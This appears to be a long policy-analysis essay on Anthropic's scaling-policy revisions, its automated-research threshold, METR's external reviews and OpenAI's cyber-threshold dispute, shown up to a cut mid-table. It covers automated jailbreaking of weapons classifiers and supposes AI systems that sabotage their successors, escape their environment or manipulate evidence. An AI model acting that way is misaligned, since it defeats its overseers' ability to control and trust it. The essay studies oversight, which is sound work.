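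thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the old clause let Anthropic follow a reckless competitor across a threshold, whereas the new policy lets it cross first. He is right about a narrow lead, since Anthropic promises to delay only if it has clear evidence that nobody else is close. The argument that one more dangerous model adds little risk is also much weaker for the company that builds the first one.

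Williams and Freund add that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for it. Anthropic has since published a framework for policymakers. It has also given itself until January 15, 2027 to publish a proposal on controlling the pace of AI development, or to explain why it decided against one.

Anthropic next argues that nobody can yet build the security its old policy would eventually have required. It cites RAND's judgement that SL5, the level meant to stop the most capable states, is "currently not possible". Karnofsky says Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance of crossing the relevant thresholds within two years. He sees no plausible way to be ready for state attackers by then without slowing down, potentially for years.

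This shows that keeping the promise could have been very expensive, but a company that promises to stop if its safeguards are not ready has already accepted that they might not be ready. RAND's judgement is also about SL5, while the minimum in version 2.2 was protection against theft by states, which Williams and Freund equate with SL4. In that version, Anthropic said its required safeguards were achievable "with sufficient investment and advance planning", although it had not yet written the standard for the next level.

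Karnofsky's better argument is that a badly chosen requirement can distort a company's priorities. He thinks the ASL-3 security standard led Anthropic to focus on a few prominent measures, such as limits on how much data can leave its network, and perhaps to neglect many smaller improvements. For ASL-4, the only options seemed to be long shots or gradual progress that would not meet the standard in time. He worries that staff who find a rule unreasonable will try to satisfy its wording and forget its purpose.

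The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. Karnofsky writes that the company's risk assessment felt subject to distorting pressure. That is a serious admission, since Anthropic's own staff decided whether each model had crossed a threshold. Removing the penalty should make it easier to be honest, but Anthropic could also have kept the penalty and let an outside body decide. An incentive also remains, because Anthropic would still have to report a security shortfall if a model crossed the novel-weapons threshold.

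Williams and Freund compare three courses Anthropic could have taken: keep the promise and pause, keep the promise and later use the escape clause, or drop the promise openly. They prefer the last, because using the clause would have tempted the company to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even when it was not. Their comparison does not include having an outsider judge the thresholds, although elsewhere they criticise Anthropic for "grading its own homework".

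The remaining dispute is about what a pause would achieve. Nine months after activating ASL-3, and despite a well-resourced randomized trial, Anthropic had no compelling evidence that the biological risk was high. Karnofsky expects a long period of being unable to show that risks are low or to convince others that they are high, and thinks pausing alone would look like crying wolf. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal that could have moved others to act. They expect a weaker reaction to a Risk Report that finds the danger unacceptable but still defends the release. Anthropic never paused under the old policy, so neither view has been tested.

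### Costs so far and costs predicted

The best-documented harm is the loss of trust. thezvi argues that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on, though he thanks the company for admitting it in advance. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. In a written exchange, a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. After version 3.0, Hubinger said he had meant that the policy clearly stated where the lines were, not that they would never move.

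Habryka thinks that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should still be held accountable for breaking a promise. That position is hard to reconcile with Karnofsky's wish that people would judge each revision on its merits, with no presumption against change. Outsiders want a promise because they will not take part when the company weighs those merits. Sam Bowman of Anthropic concedes that the company misjudged how politics would develop, but says that the new commitments still carry some weight because they make more of its work verifiable. The complaints show that some people relied on the promise and now feel misled, but not how many others feel the same way.

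The effect on other companies is so far a prediction. Williams and Freund fear that competitors will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything in return. This is plausible, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one. Karnofsky hopes that other companies will make similar changes, which he regards as improvements. Williams and Freund, writing within weeks of the announcement, name no company that had followed. Companies have their own reasons to relax a rule, so showing that one followed Anthropic would require evidence that it later loosened its policy and some sign that Anthropic's example influenced it. At least one competitor, OpenAI, held back after Anthropic withdrew its promise, when it slowed down in August 2026.

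Williams and Freund also predict that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. The closest thing to a test of this prediction came in August 2026, when the company acknowledged that its models might significantly help the people covered by its novel-weapons threshold. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have needed ASL-4 protections unless it could show that those models were far enough below a related threshold, for help to state weapons programmes. The old policy might therefore have delayed a release, but this is uncertain because the two thresholds describe different attackers and Anthropic could have used the escape clause.

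### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

In place of the promise, version 3.0 requires Anthropic to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. The company describes them as public goals on which it will openly grade itself, not as hard commitments. In the current edition, Anthropic (2026) says it will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious just because it cannot meet that goal. Anthropic must discuss changes to the Roadmap and any missed goals in its Risk Reports. Version 3.0 does not require the board to approve changes to the Roadmap.

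Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the earlier wording of each goal the company has finished or significantly changed.

| Goal | Target date | Result by October 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Begin one to three ambitious security projects | April 1, 2026 | Two under way, logged on April 2 |
| List what an extremely secure research environment would need, with costs and timelines | May 15, later September 30, 2026 | "Broadly achieved", with little work on physical security |
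| Build a prototype that ties a model's outputs to known weights | September 30, 2026 | Built, under a broader name |
| Write an internal report on data retention | April 1, 2026 | Finished on March 29 |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | July 1, 2026 | Declared complete on July 8 |
| Uphold Claude's constitution | October 1, 2026 | Reworded in July, retired on October 19 |
| Build internal red-teaming that outperforms the bug bounty | January 1, 2027 | Completed on October 6 |

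Anthropic postponed the work on a secure environment ten days before it was due. It said it was moving people to a broad effort to harden its ordinary systems, which it expected to do more for safety. That fits Karnofsky's worry about neglected basics, and Anthropic later added data centre security to the broader goal. The company was less convincing about data retention. It had promised to follow its report with either a new goal or an announcement that there would be none. It announced that there would be none because other internal processes would supply enough pressure, even though it had created the Roadmap on the theory that public deadlines supply pressure that internal processes do not.

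The goal on Claude's constitution, the document that describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, has the weakest record. Anthropic first planned to update the public text within 90 days of relevant internal changes. In July it "clarified" that the 90 days would begin when it deployed a model trained on the new text, which could be much later. Then it retired the whole goal 18 days after the target date. It had kept the constitution public and assessed its models against it. But it had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than intended, and had stopped routinely checking samples of its training data because the checks found nothing that existing reviews missed. That may be a good reason to stop the checks, but readers can't tell from the label "retired" which parts of the goal Anthropic met and where it fell short.

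### Grading the red-teaming goal

The red-teaming goal came closest to a test fixed in advance. On February 19, 2026, Anthropic said it would build an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers. The method had to match or exceed the collective abilities of the several hundred people in Anthropic's bug bounty. Anthropic would judge this in a report on whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than the bounty's. Anthropic had moderate confidence it would succeed.

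Anthropic declared the goal complete almost three months early. It had compared an automated system with the bounties it ran on its biological weapons classifiers between April 20 and September 11. The comparison covered 24 pairs, from eight questions and three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human submission in 23 pairs and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

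The result is unlikely to be luck. The 24 pairs are not independent, since they reuse the same eight questions, but an evenly matched system would win on all eight only about once in 256 tries. The best human submission is also much harder to beat than the average participant's.

Still, this comparison differs somewhat from the one Anthropic had described. Beating the best entry on each question shows that the system finds stronger attacks, but the collective ability of hundreds of people also includes the variety of attacks they find. Suppose the participants found thirty different ways past a classifier and the system found one that worked better than all of them. The system would win every comparison, but a company that blocked only the system's method would still be vulnerable to the other thirty. The announcement also covered only biological classifiers, although the goal had included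 chemical weapons.

Anthropic judged the result itself and named no outside reviewer. It published a paragraph in the Roadmap's log and said it planned a more detailed blog post. In that paragraph, Anthropic did not explain how it ranked one jailbreak against another, how many attempts the system made or whether the system had learned from the human submissions. The last point matters most, because a system that starts from the participants' best ideas could outperform the participants and still be unable to replace them.

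The phrase "more substantial in aggregate" could be tested in several reasonable ways, and when Anthropic set the goal, it did not say which it would use. It could have specified the questions and the scoring rule before the bounties opened in April, and kept them confidential if publication would have helped attackers. When it removed the goal from the Roadmap in October, it did not set another for red-teaming.

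## Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

When Anthropic gave up its general promise to pause, it kept two narrower promises to delay development. Both depend on its threshold for automated AI research, which covers AI systems that can do the work of AI researchers or greatly speed it up. Anthropic considers this capability dangerous because faster research would make every other danger in its policy arrive sooner. A system that helps build its successor could also tamper with how that successor behaves.

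Anthropic has worded the threshold five different ways since October 2024. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains the latest wording and a record of earlier changes.

| Version | Date | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | AI that can fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, with a higher level for dramatic acceleration |
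| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | AI that can compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | AI that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers, or progress at twice the rate expected without AI's help |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | As in 3.1, but progress must also be twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much |

In 2025, Anthropic could in principle check whether a model had reached the lower level by giving it a junior researcher's tasks. Since then, Anthropic has also had to estimate how fast AI is improving and why, which takes months of data and considerable judgement.

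### Ruling out the threshold for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6

The 2025 wording required Anthropic to write an affirmative case if a model could replace an entry-level researcher. In it, the company would identify the most pressing risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic decided that neither Opus 4.5 nor Opus 4.6 had reached the threshold, but it found this increasingly hard to show.

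By the time of Opus 4.6, most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy to show that a model lacked a skill. Anthropic's judgment of that model therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic admitted in its update log that ruling out that a model had reached the threshold now required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

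When it launched Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than that one. The policy required such a risk argument only for models past the threshold, so the promise was a limited form of precautionary activation. Anthropic published the report for Opus 4.6 on February 10, 2026, as promised. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy, and by March 3 Anthropic had also given it a revised version to review.

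The promise worked well as a criterion fixed in advance. Anthropic made it before releasing the next model and tied it to a comparison with a named predecessor, which is much easier to judge than whether a model could replace a junior researcher. The promise was also easy to keep, since it committed Anthropic only to writing a report, not to holding back a model.

METR was less satisfied with how Anthropic handled the same question in its first Risk Report, in February 2026. Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low, but METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The survey covered only 16 people, its answer options were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people are bad at judging AI's effect on their work. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer, 6% of the sample, as a "no".

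METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked that AI might greatly accelerate research before it could fully automate it. This omission was odd because the threshold in version 3.0 was about acceleration.

METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a major field of research. Anthropic's verdict was therefore probably right, but for reasons it had not given. Such evidence would not be available if a company kept its best model for its own researchers, because outsiders could neither test the model nor notice what it had automated.

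METR recommended larger and more detailed surveys, and other evidence that would give earlier warning.

### The definition of April 2

Five weeks after version 3.0, Anthropic replaced the phrase about compressing two years into one. It said readers had pointed out that the phrase could mean either that AI doubles the rate at which models improve or that it doubles researchers' productivity. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) specifies that the company meant the rate of improvement.

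Version 3.1 took effect on April 2, 2026, five days before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, so the company must have already known a good deal about the model. Mythos Preview came with an estimate that it made Anthropic's staff four times as productive, which the company said it took seriously. If the threshold had been a doubling of productivity, the model would have far exceeded it by that estimate.

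The fourfold figure is itself doubtful. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, the figure means Anthropic would be indifferent between having its AI and having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding, which it considers very unlikely. Similar figures had been doubted earlier. In *wunan's shortform*, a LessWrong post, wunan discusses an Anthropic system card in which heavy users reported a median twofold gain, and suspects that such reports are inflated.

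Anthropic has a good defence of its choice between the two readings. "Two years of AI progress" in one year most naturally describes how fast AI improves, and staff can feel much more productive without their company's models improving any faster. The change probably counts as a clarification, although it excluded the reading under which the next model would have crossed the threshold.

Another change in version 3.1 is harder to describe that way. Version 3.0 measured acceleration against the years 2018 to 2024, a period whose record anyone can study. Version 3.1 measured it against the rate Anthropic would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions" to research. Anyone estimating that rate has to work out what would have happened without those contributions, and outsiders lack most of the data to do so. Anthropic wrote in its update log that neither of its edits significantly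 changed the policy's substance, but it conceded in the changelog attached to the policy that the new definition involved "some substantive changes" to bring it closer to what the company had intended.

### What doubling the rate of progress means

There are two ways to cross the threshold under the current definition. One is to have models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. The other is "dramatic acceleration", meaning two years of normal progress in one year.

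Anthropic illustrates this with a baseline year in which computing power for training grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold scale-up. Each year's gain multiplies the last, so two such years give an 81-fold scale-up. Doubling the rate of progress means achieving that in one year, not the 18-fold scale-up from doubling nine.

The example also shows why doubling researchers' output would not be enough. AI can write code quickly, but chips and data centres take a long time to build. If computing power still grew only threefold in the year, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient to make up the difference, which normally takes three years.

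The definition also requires it to be plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity. Plausibility is a low bar, but a sensible one, because a company that had to prove the cause might not do so before the next model arrived.

Finally, Anthropic need only "observe or expect" the doubling for the threshold to be met. Benchmark scores describe finished models, so a company that waited for them to show a faster trend would respond late. Allowing expectations avoids this delay, but it makes the verdict depend on the company's private forecasts.

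Anthropic revised the baseline again on July 8, after someone asked about a case where AI progress is steady or slowing but would have been far slower without AI. Suppose models gained 10 points a year on some index in their best years before AI contributed much, and they still gain 10 but would now gain only 5 without AI's help. The current rate is double what Anthropic would expect without AI, so it satisfies the doubling test in version 3.1. Under version 3.4, progress must also be double the fastest extended rate Anthropic saw before AI contributed significantly, over at least three generations of models, so models would have to gain 20 points a year.

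Anthropic explained that the threshold should capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing pace. If AI's help only offsets a slowdown elsewhere, the trend might continue without accelerating. The same reasoning may explain another edit, which Anthropic did not mention in its changelog. Version 3.1 required only that the trend "could lead" to greater acceleration, but now this must seem likely.

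Both edits make the threshold harder to cross, and the argument for them is reasonable. But in the steady case, AI would already account for half of all progress, and the company would depend heavily on systems that might be able to sabotage its work. The new baseline also depends on a judgment about when AI's contributions became significant. Counting a fast period as mostly human work would raise the rate that later progress has to double.

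The change was poorly timed, because Anthropic's next Risk Report covered its models as of July 15, only a week later. Anthropic admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In both versions of the policy, it also wrote that it might be sensible to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure and carry lighter requirements, but it has not yet added any.

### "Less than a factor of 2"

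In its August 14 Risk Report, Anthropic concluded that it had not crossed the threshold. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code in the company's products. Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. It rated the risk as low but was less sure of this than before because, as rud.is notes, its best task-based tests had saturated.

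This time the company relied more on leading indicators, internal measures that respond to acceleration before benchmark scores do. In the public version, it said these indicators showed an acceleration of "less than a factor of 2". Anthropic mostly attributed the 2025 speed-up to causes other than AI, but believed AI had since become a key reason the faster trend continued.

The private version of the report was less reassuring. Brinsa (2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*) writes that it put Anthropic's central estimate just below a factor of two, and that the company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low. Anthropic then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

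METR read the private version and published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on November 5. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and it thought the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold on July 15. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

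In Anthropic's example, an acceleration of 1.97 corresponds to a 76-fold yearly scale-up, compared with 81-fold at the threshold. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell those apart. "Less than a factor of 2" accurately described the central estimate, but it left out that the estimate was almost at the threshold and that Anthropic considered a crossing plausible.

The verdict may still have been right. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold in July. The dispute is over how to decide a close call. In 2024 and 2025, Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold, and it could hardly have done so while thinking it plausible that it had crossed. Under the current wording, the threshold is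 met only "if we determine" that it is. In this case uncertainty counted in favour of "not crossed", whereas it used to count in favour of more safeguards, as it did for Opus 4 and biological weapons.

Outside review has the same problem. Anthropic must arrange a full external review when a Risk Report covers a model past this threshold and has redactions that would stop an outside researcher from assessing its conclusions. But Anthropic decides whether a model is past the threshold, and if it decides the model is not, that decision needs no outside review unless the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. METR's review happened because Anthropic voluntarily gave it access. The review appeared 83 days after the report, whereas under the full procedure Anthropic asks reviewers for comments within 30 days.

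### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The review was part of a larger investigation, which METR published the same day as its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on the investigation from August 12 to October 29. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. It did not ask to try the unreleased models.

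Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to tasks that people can specify clearly and grade. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

Its main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR also tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too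 low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise unchanged progress. He thinks this interpretation no longer works once unreleased internal models are included.

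METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80%, though other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. Staff disagreed about the causes. One researcher said colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried many more ideas, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The gap between 12 and 2 supports Anthropic's decision in April not to define the threshold by productivity.

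Even agreement that progress had doubled would not settle whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. If the old rate of progress was 1, the new rate is 2, and AI supplies 80% of the increase, then progress without AI would now be 1.2. The new rate is double the old one but only 1.67 times the rate expected without AI, and version 3.4 requires it to be double both. On this reading, observed progress would have to reach about 2.7 times the old rate to meet the threshold. METR's rough guess can be interpreted in other ways, and informed readers disagree. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote after reading her colleagues' assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

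Outsiders can't resolve the disagreement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, and it could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The missing material includes forecasts for future models and, as Mowshowitz notes, an analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress. METR said the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

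METR reports that Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential details that might help competitors speed up. Sam McCandlish, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check. Anthropic's reason is serious, because publishing ways to speed up AI research could worsen the danger the threshold is meant to address. But the reason for redacting also becomes stronger as Anthropic speeds up, so the public would see the least evidence when the acceleration was greatest, unless Anthropic gave more of it to reviewers who could publish their own summaries.

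### Three filings and a system card

The first public statement that Anthropic had met the threshold appeared in a document for investors. On October 26, 2026, the company filed a registration statement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, as companies must before selling shares to the public. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on November 2, and a second amendment on November 10. Zinner compared the three versions.

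In October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. On November 2, it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Eight days later, it announced that it had determined "that we have met this threshold". It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. It also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

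The change from "may imminently meet" to "have met" came five days after METR published its findings, but the timing does not show that METR caused it. The contribution of the share sale is also unclear. A company has a reason to disclose important risks in a registration statement because it can face legal claims if it leaves them out. Investors might also read the disclosure as a sign of valuable technology. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

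The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's newest model, is dated November 9, the day before the determination. In it, Anthropic said that it did not consider Mythos 5.2 to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that it did not think the model was close to replacing all of its researchers.

As Zinner points out, the two statements can both be true, because the system card concerns one model and the filing concerns the company's trajectory. The difference also results from how Anthropic rewrote the threshold. It is now a rate of progress across a series of models, so it doesn't really apply to a single model such as Mythos 5.2. Still, someone who read only the system card would have concluded that Anthropic had not met the threshold.

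Using the "expect" clause was cautious, because waiting for observed results would have kept Anthropic's answer at "not yet" for longer. But the company did not say in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Its forecasts were also redacted from METR's assessment, so nobody outside can tell whether it decided early or late.

### What the determination triggered

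The policy pairs the threshold with a set of safety projects, which Anthropic was already pursuing. Meeting the threshold does not automatically require Anthropic to stop anything. The projects include ambitious security research, systematic checks of its models' behaviour, and comprehensive logs of critical AI development, which Anthropic would search for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. They also include the red-teaming system that Anthropic had declared complete in October, five weeks before the determination.

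Anthropic recommends a far higher standard for the whole industry: a strong argument covering state-backed users, malicious insiders and the models themselves. It says the controls on insiders will probably have to apply even to a company's chief executive. It also wants developers to consider whether their AI systems have manipulated the evidence, since AI may by then be producing much of it.

As with novel weapons, Anthropic has not promised to meet this standard on its own, but it must discuss the matter in its next Risk Report, due by mid-February 2027.

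The determination may also make external review mandatory, but the policy's wording leaves a gap. The policy requires external review for reports on "highly capable" models, which it defines as models that cross this threshold. Anthropic says it has met the threshold because of models it has not yet built. Under a literal reading, the next Risk Report might cover no highly capable model, and Anthropic could then treat external review as optional. Anthropic could close the gap by treating its determination as sufficient to require the review.

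Expecting to cross the threshold could also trigger one of the two promises to delay development, but only if Anthropic had clear evidence that no competitor was close.

In the November 10 filing, Anthropic said it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications", and that more reports would follow. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated November 17. On November 20, METR published new results for public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) and warned that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

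On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the next model will come out six weeks later than planned, more than 100 employees are moving to safety work, and Amodei has asked Congress for rules on AI.

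The delay came 20 days after the determination, and Anthropic seems to have acted at its own discretion. It has now held back a model under a policy that mostly doesn't promise a pause, though it never paused under the earlier policy that did. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial". If METR's central estimate is right, Anthropic now makes as much progress in six weeks as it would have made in about twelve at the earlier rate.

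However, pausing general release does not directly address the danger this threshold describes. A model starts to speed up research when Anthropic's own staff begin using it, which can be well before the public does. To slow that process, Anthropic would have to limit its internal use of new models or move researchers to other work, as it is doing with the 100 employees.

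## OpenAI's High cyber threshold and the dispute under California law

In February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without a safeguard that its framework appeared to require. OpenAI explained that it had intended a narrower requirement, but it did not change the framework's wording. Anthropic, by contrast, had changed its thresholds by publishing new wording, which outsiders could compare with the old. Five weeks before OpenAI's release, a California law had taken effect that allows the state to fine a company for breaking its own framework.

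### High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or seriously injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model reaches the High level if it significantly increases an existing danger, and the Critical level if it creates a danger with no close precedent.

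| Ability | What counts as High | What High requires | What counts as Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Meaningful help for novices making known threats | Strong security, and safeguards against misuse before external release | Helping an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or making a threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of valuable software flaws | Strong security, safeguards against misuse for external release, and safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or carrying out new kinds of attack from a broad goal |
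| AI self-improvement | The equivalent of a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Strong security | Fully automated AI research |

OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it deploys a model rated High, and during development as well if the model is rated Critical. It had not yet written a standard for Critical safeguards, so it promised to halt further development of any Critical model until it had. That promise became relevant in September 2026, when OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities Critical.

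The misalignment safeguards in the cyber row protect against a model that pursues aims its developers did not intend. Such a model, if it had High cyber skills, might break out of the environment where OpenAI runs it. OpenAI's examples include a second AI system that stops harmful actions, human approval for an agent's actions, and limits on internet access.

OpenAI starts with automated tests to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. For each test, it sets in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached the threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results and can ask for more evidence, such as laboratory studies. The scores do not bind the group, because the determination also reflects "holistic judgment". The group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision.

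They also appoint the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without its participation. OpenAI's board can reverse their decisions. Changes to the framework go through the same process, so unless the board steps in, the person who decides whether to release a model can also change the rule the model has to satisfy. At Anthropic, the board has to approve each change.

### The April 2025 rewrite

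The current structure dates from the second version of the framework, released on April 15, 2025. OpenAI removed the Low and Medium levels, which it said had no operational role. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to its research categories, which cover abilities it studies but does not formally track. It also removed persuasion from the framework.

OpenAI now tracks an ability only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It decided that persuasion did not qualify and that it would instead handle the problem through its rules for how models behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. Unlike the old persuasion category, none of these measures makes a release depend on a test result. In 2024, OpenAI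 had rated GPT-4o's persuasive ability Medium, one level below the rating that would have blocked its release under the first framework.

There is a reasonable case for the removal, because manipulation tends to do its damage gradually and across many people, which makes it hard to say what score would mean catastrophe. But OpenAI introduced the five conditions in the same document that applied them, so outsiders could not examine the conditions before seeing which categories failed them.

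OpenAI also split up a category called model autonomy. It kept self-improvement on the list of tracked abilities, for which it has to set thresholds and run tests. It made long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions (such as a cyberattack) without human direction, a research category because its account of the danger from that ability was not yet mature enough. OpenAI promised only to work towards a threshold and tests for long-range autonomy, and ten months later it still had no robust test.

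Under a new clause, if another company develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of ability. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, so the clause does not cover a competitor that is only about to cross a threshold, whereas Anthropic's clause did. OpenAI must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's.

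The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it would only limit one. Suppose protection could be scored out of 10, and OpenAI requires an 8 when a competitor releases a dangerous model with a 3. OpenAI could drop to a 4 and still be more protective than the competitor, and so could any other company with the same clause. Every company could end up just above the least careful one. The obstacle is that OpenAI must itself judge that the overall risk would hardly rise, which is easier to conclude once a dangerous model is already available. Even when OpenAI does not invoke the clause, its Safety Advisory Group considers other companies' models when judging whether safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI does not have to announce that.

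### Treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High

In November 2025, OpenAI wrote that its newest coding model was below the High threshold in cybersecurity, but that it expected models to cross it soon. GPT-5.3-Codex came out on February 5, 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as the first model to pass all three of the company's cyber tests, which use hacking puzzles, known flaws in web applications, and simulated networks that the model has to break into.

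The clearest improvement was in the simulated networks, where the new model succeeded in 12 of 15 scenarios and its predecessor in 8. OpenAI added four of those scenarios for this release, but it ran both models on all 15, so the totals are comparable. On the 11 older scenarios alone, the new model still led by 10 to 8.

OpenAI considers passing all three tests necessary but not sufficient for High, because the simulated networks mostly lack the defenders that real networks have. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High but could not rule it out, so it applied the safeguards against misuse as a precaution. These included monitoring for dangerous requests and identity checks for people who often use the riskier functions. Anthropic had handled its biological threshold the same way nine months earlier.

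As a safeguard against misalignment, OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of its coding models for five months, but it reviewed actions only after they had happened. OpenAI conceded that this could not prevent harm well enough for a Safeguards Report, in which it has to show that its protections are sufficient.

OpenAI then added a note to the system card, saying it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that any High cyber model needed misalignment safeguards for internal use. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when High cyber ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and that it had no evidence GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy. It promised to make this more explicit in future versions of the framework.

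The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore California law. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the allegation and OpenAI's reply that it was confident it had complied. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and wrote that the requirement "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

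### The text and the two readings

Four passages in the framework bear on the question.

| Passage | Reading on which the safeguards were due | Reading on which they were not |
|---|---|---|
| The cyber row requires misalignment safeguards "for large-scale internal deployment" | The scale of internal use is the only condition | The requirement applies only to the danger described beside it |
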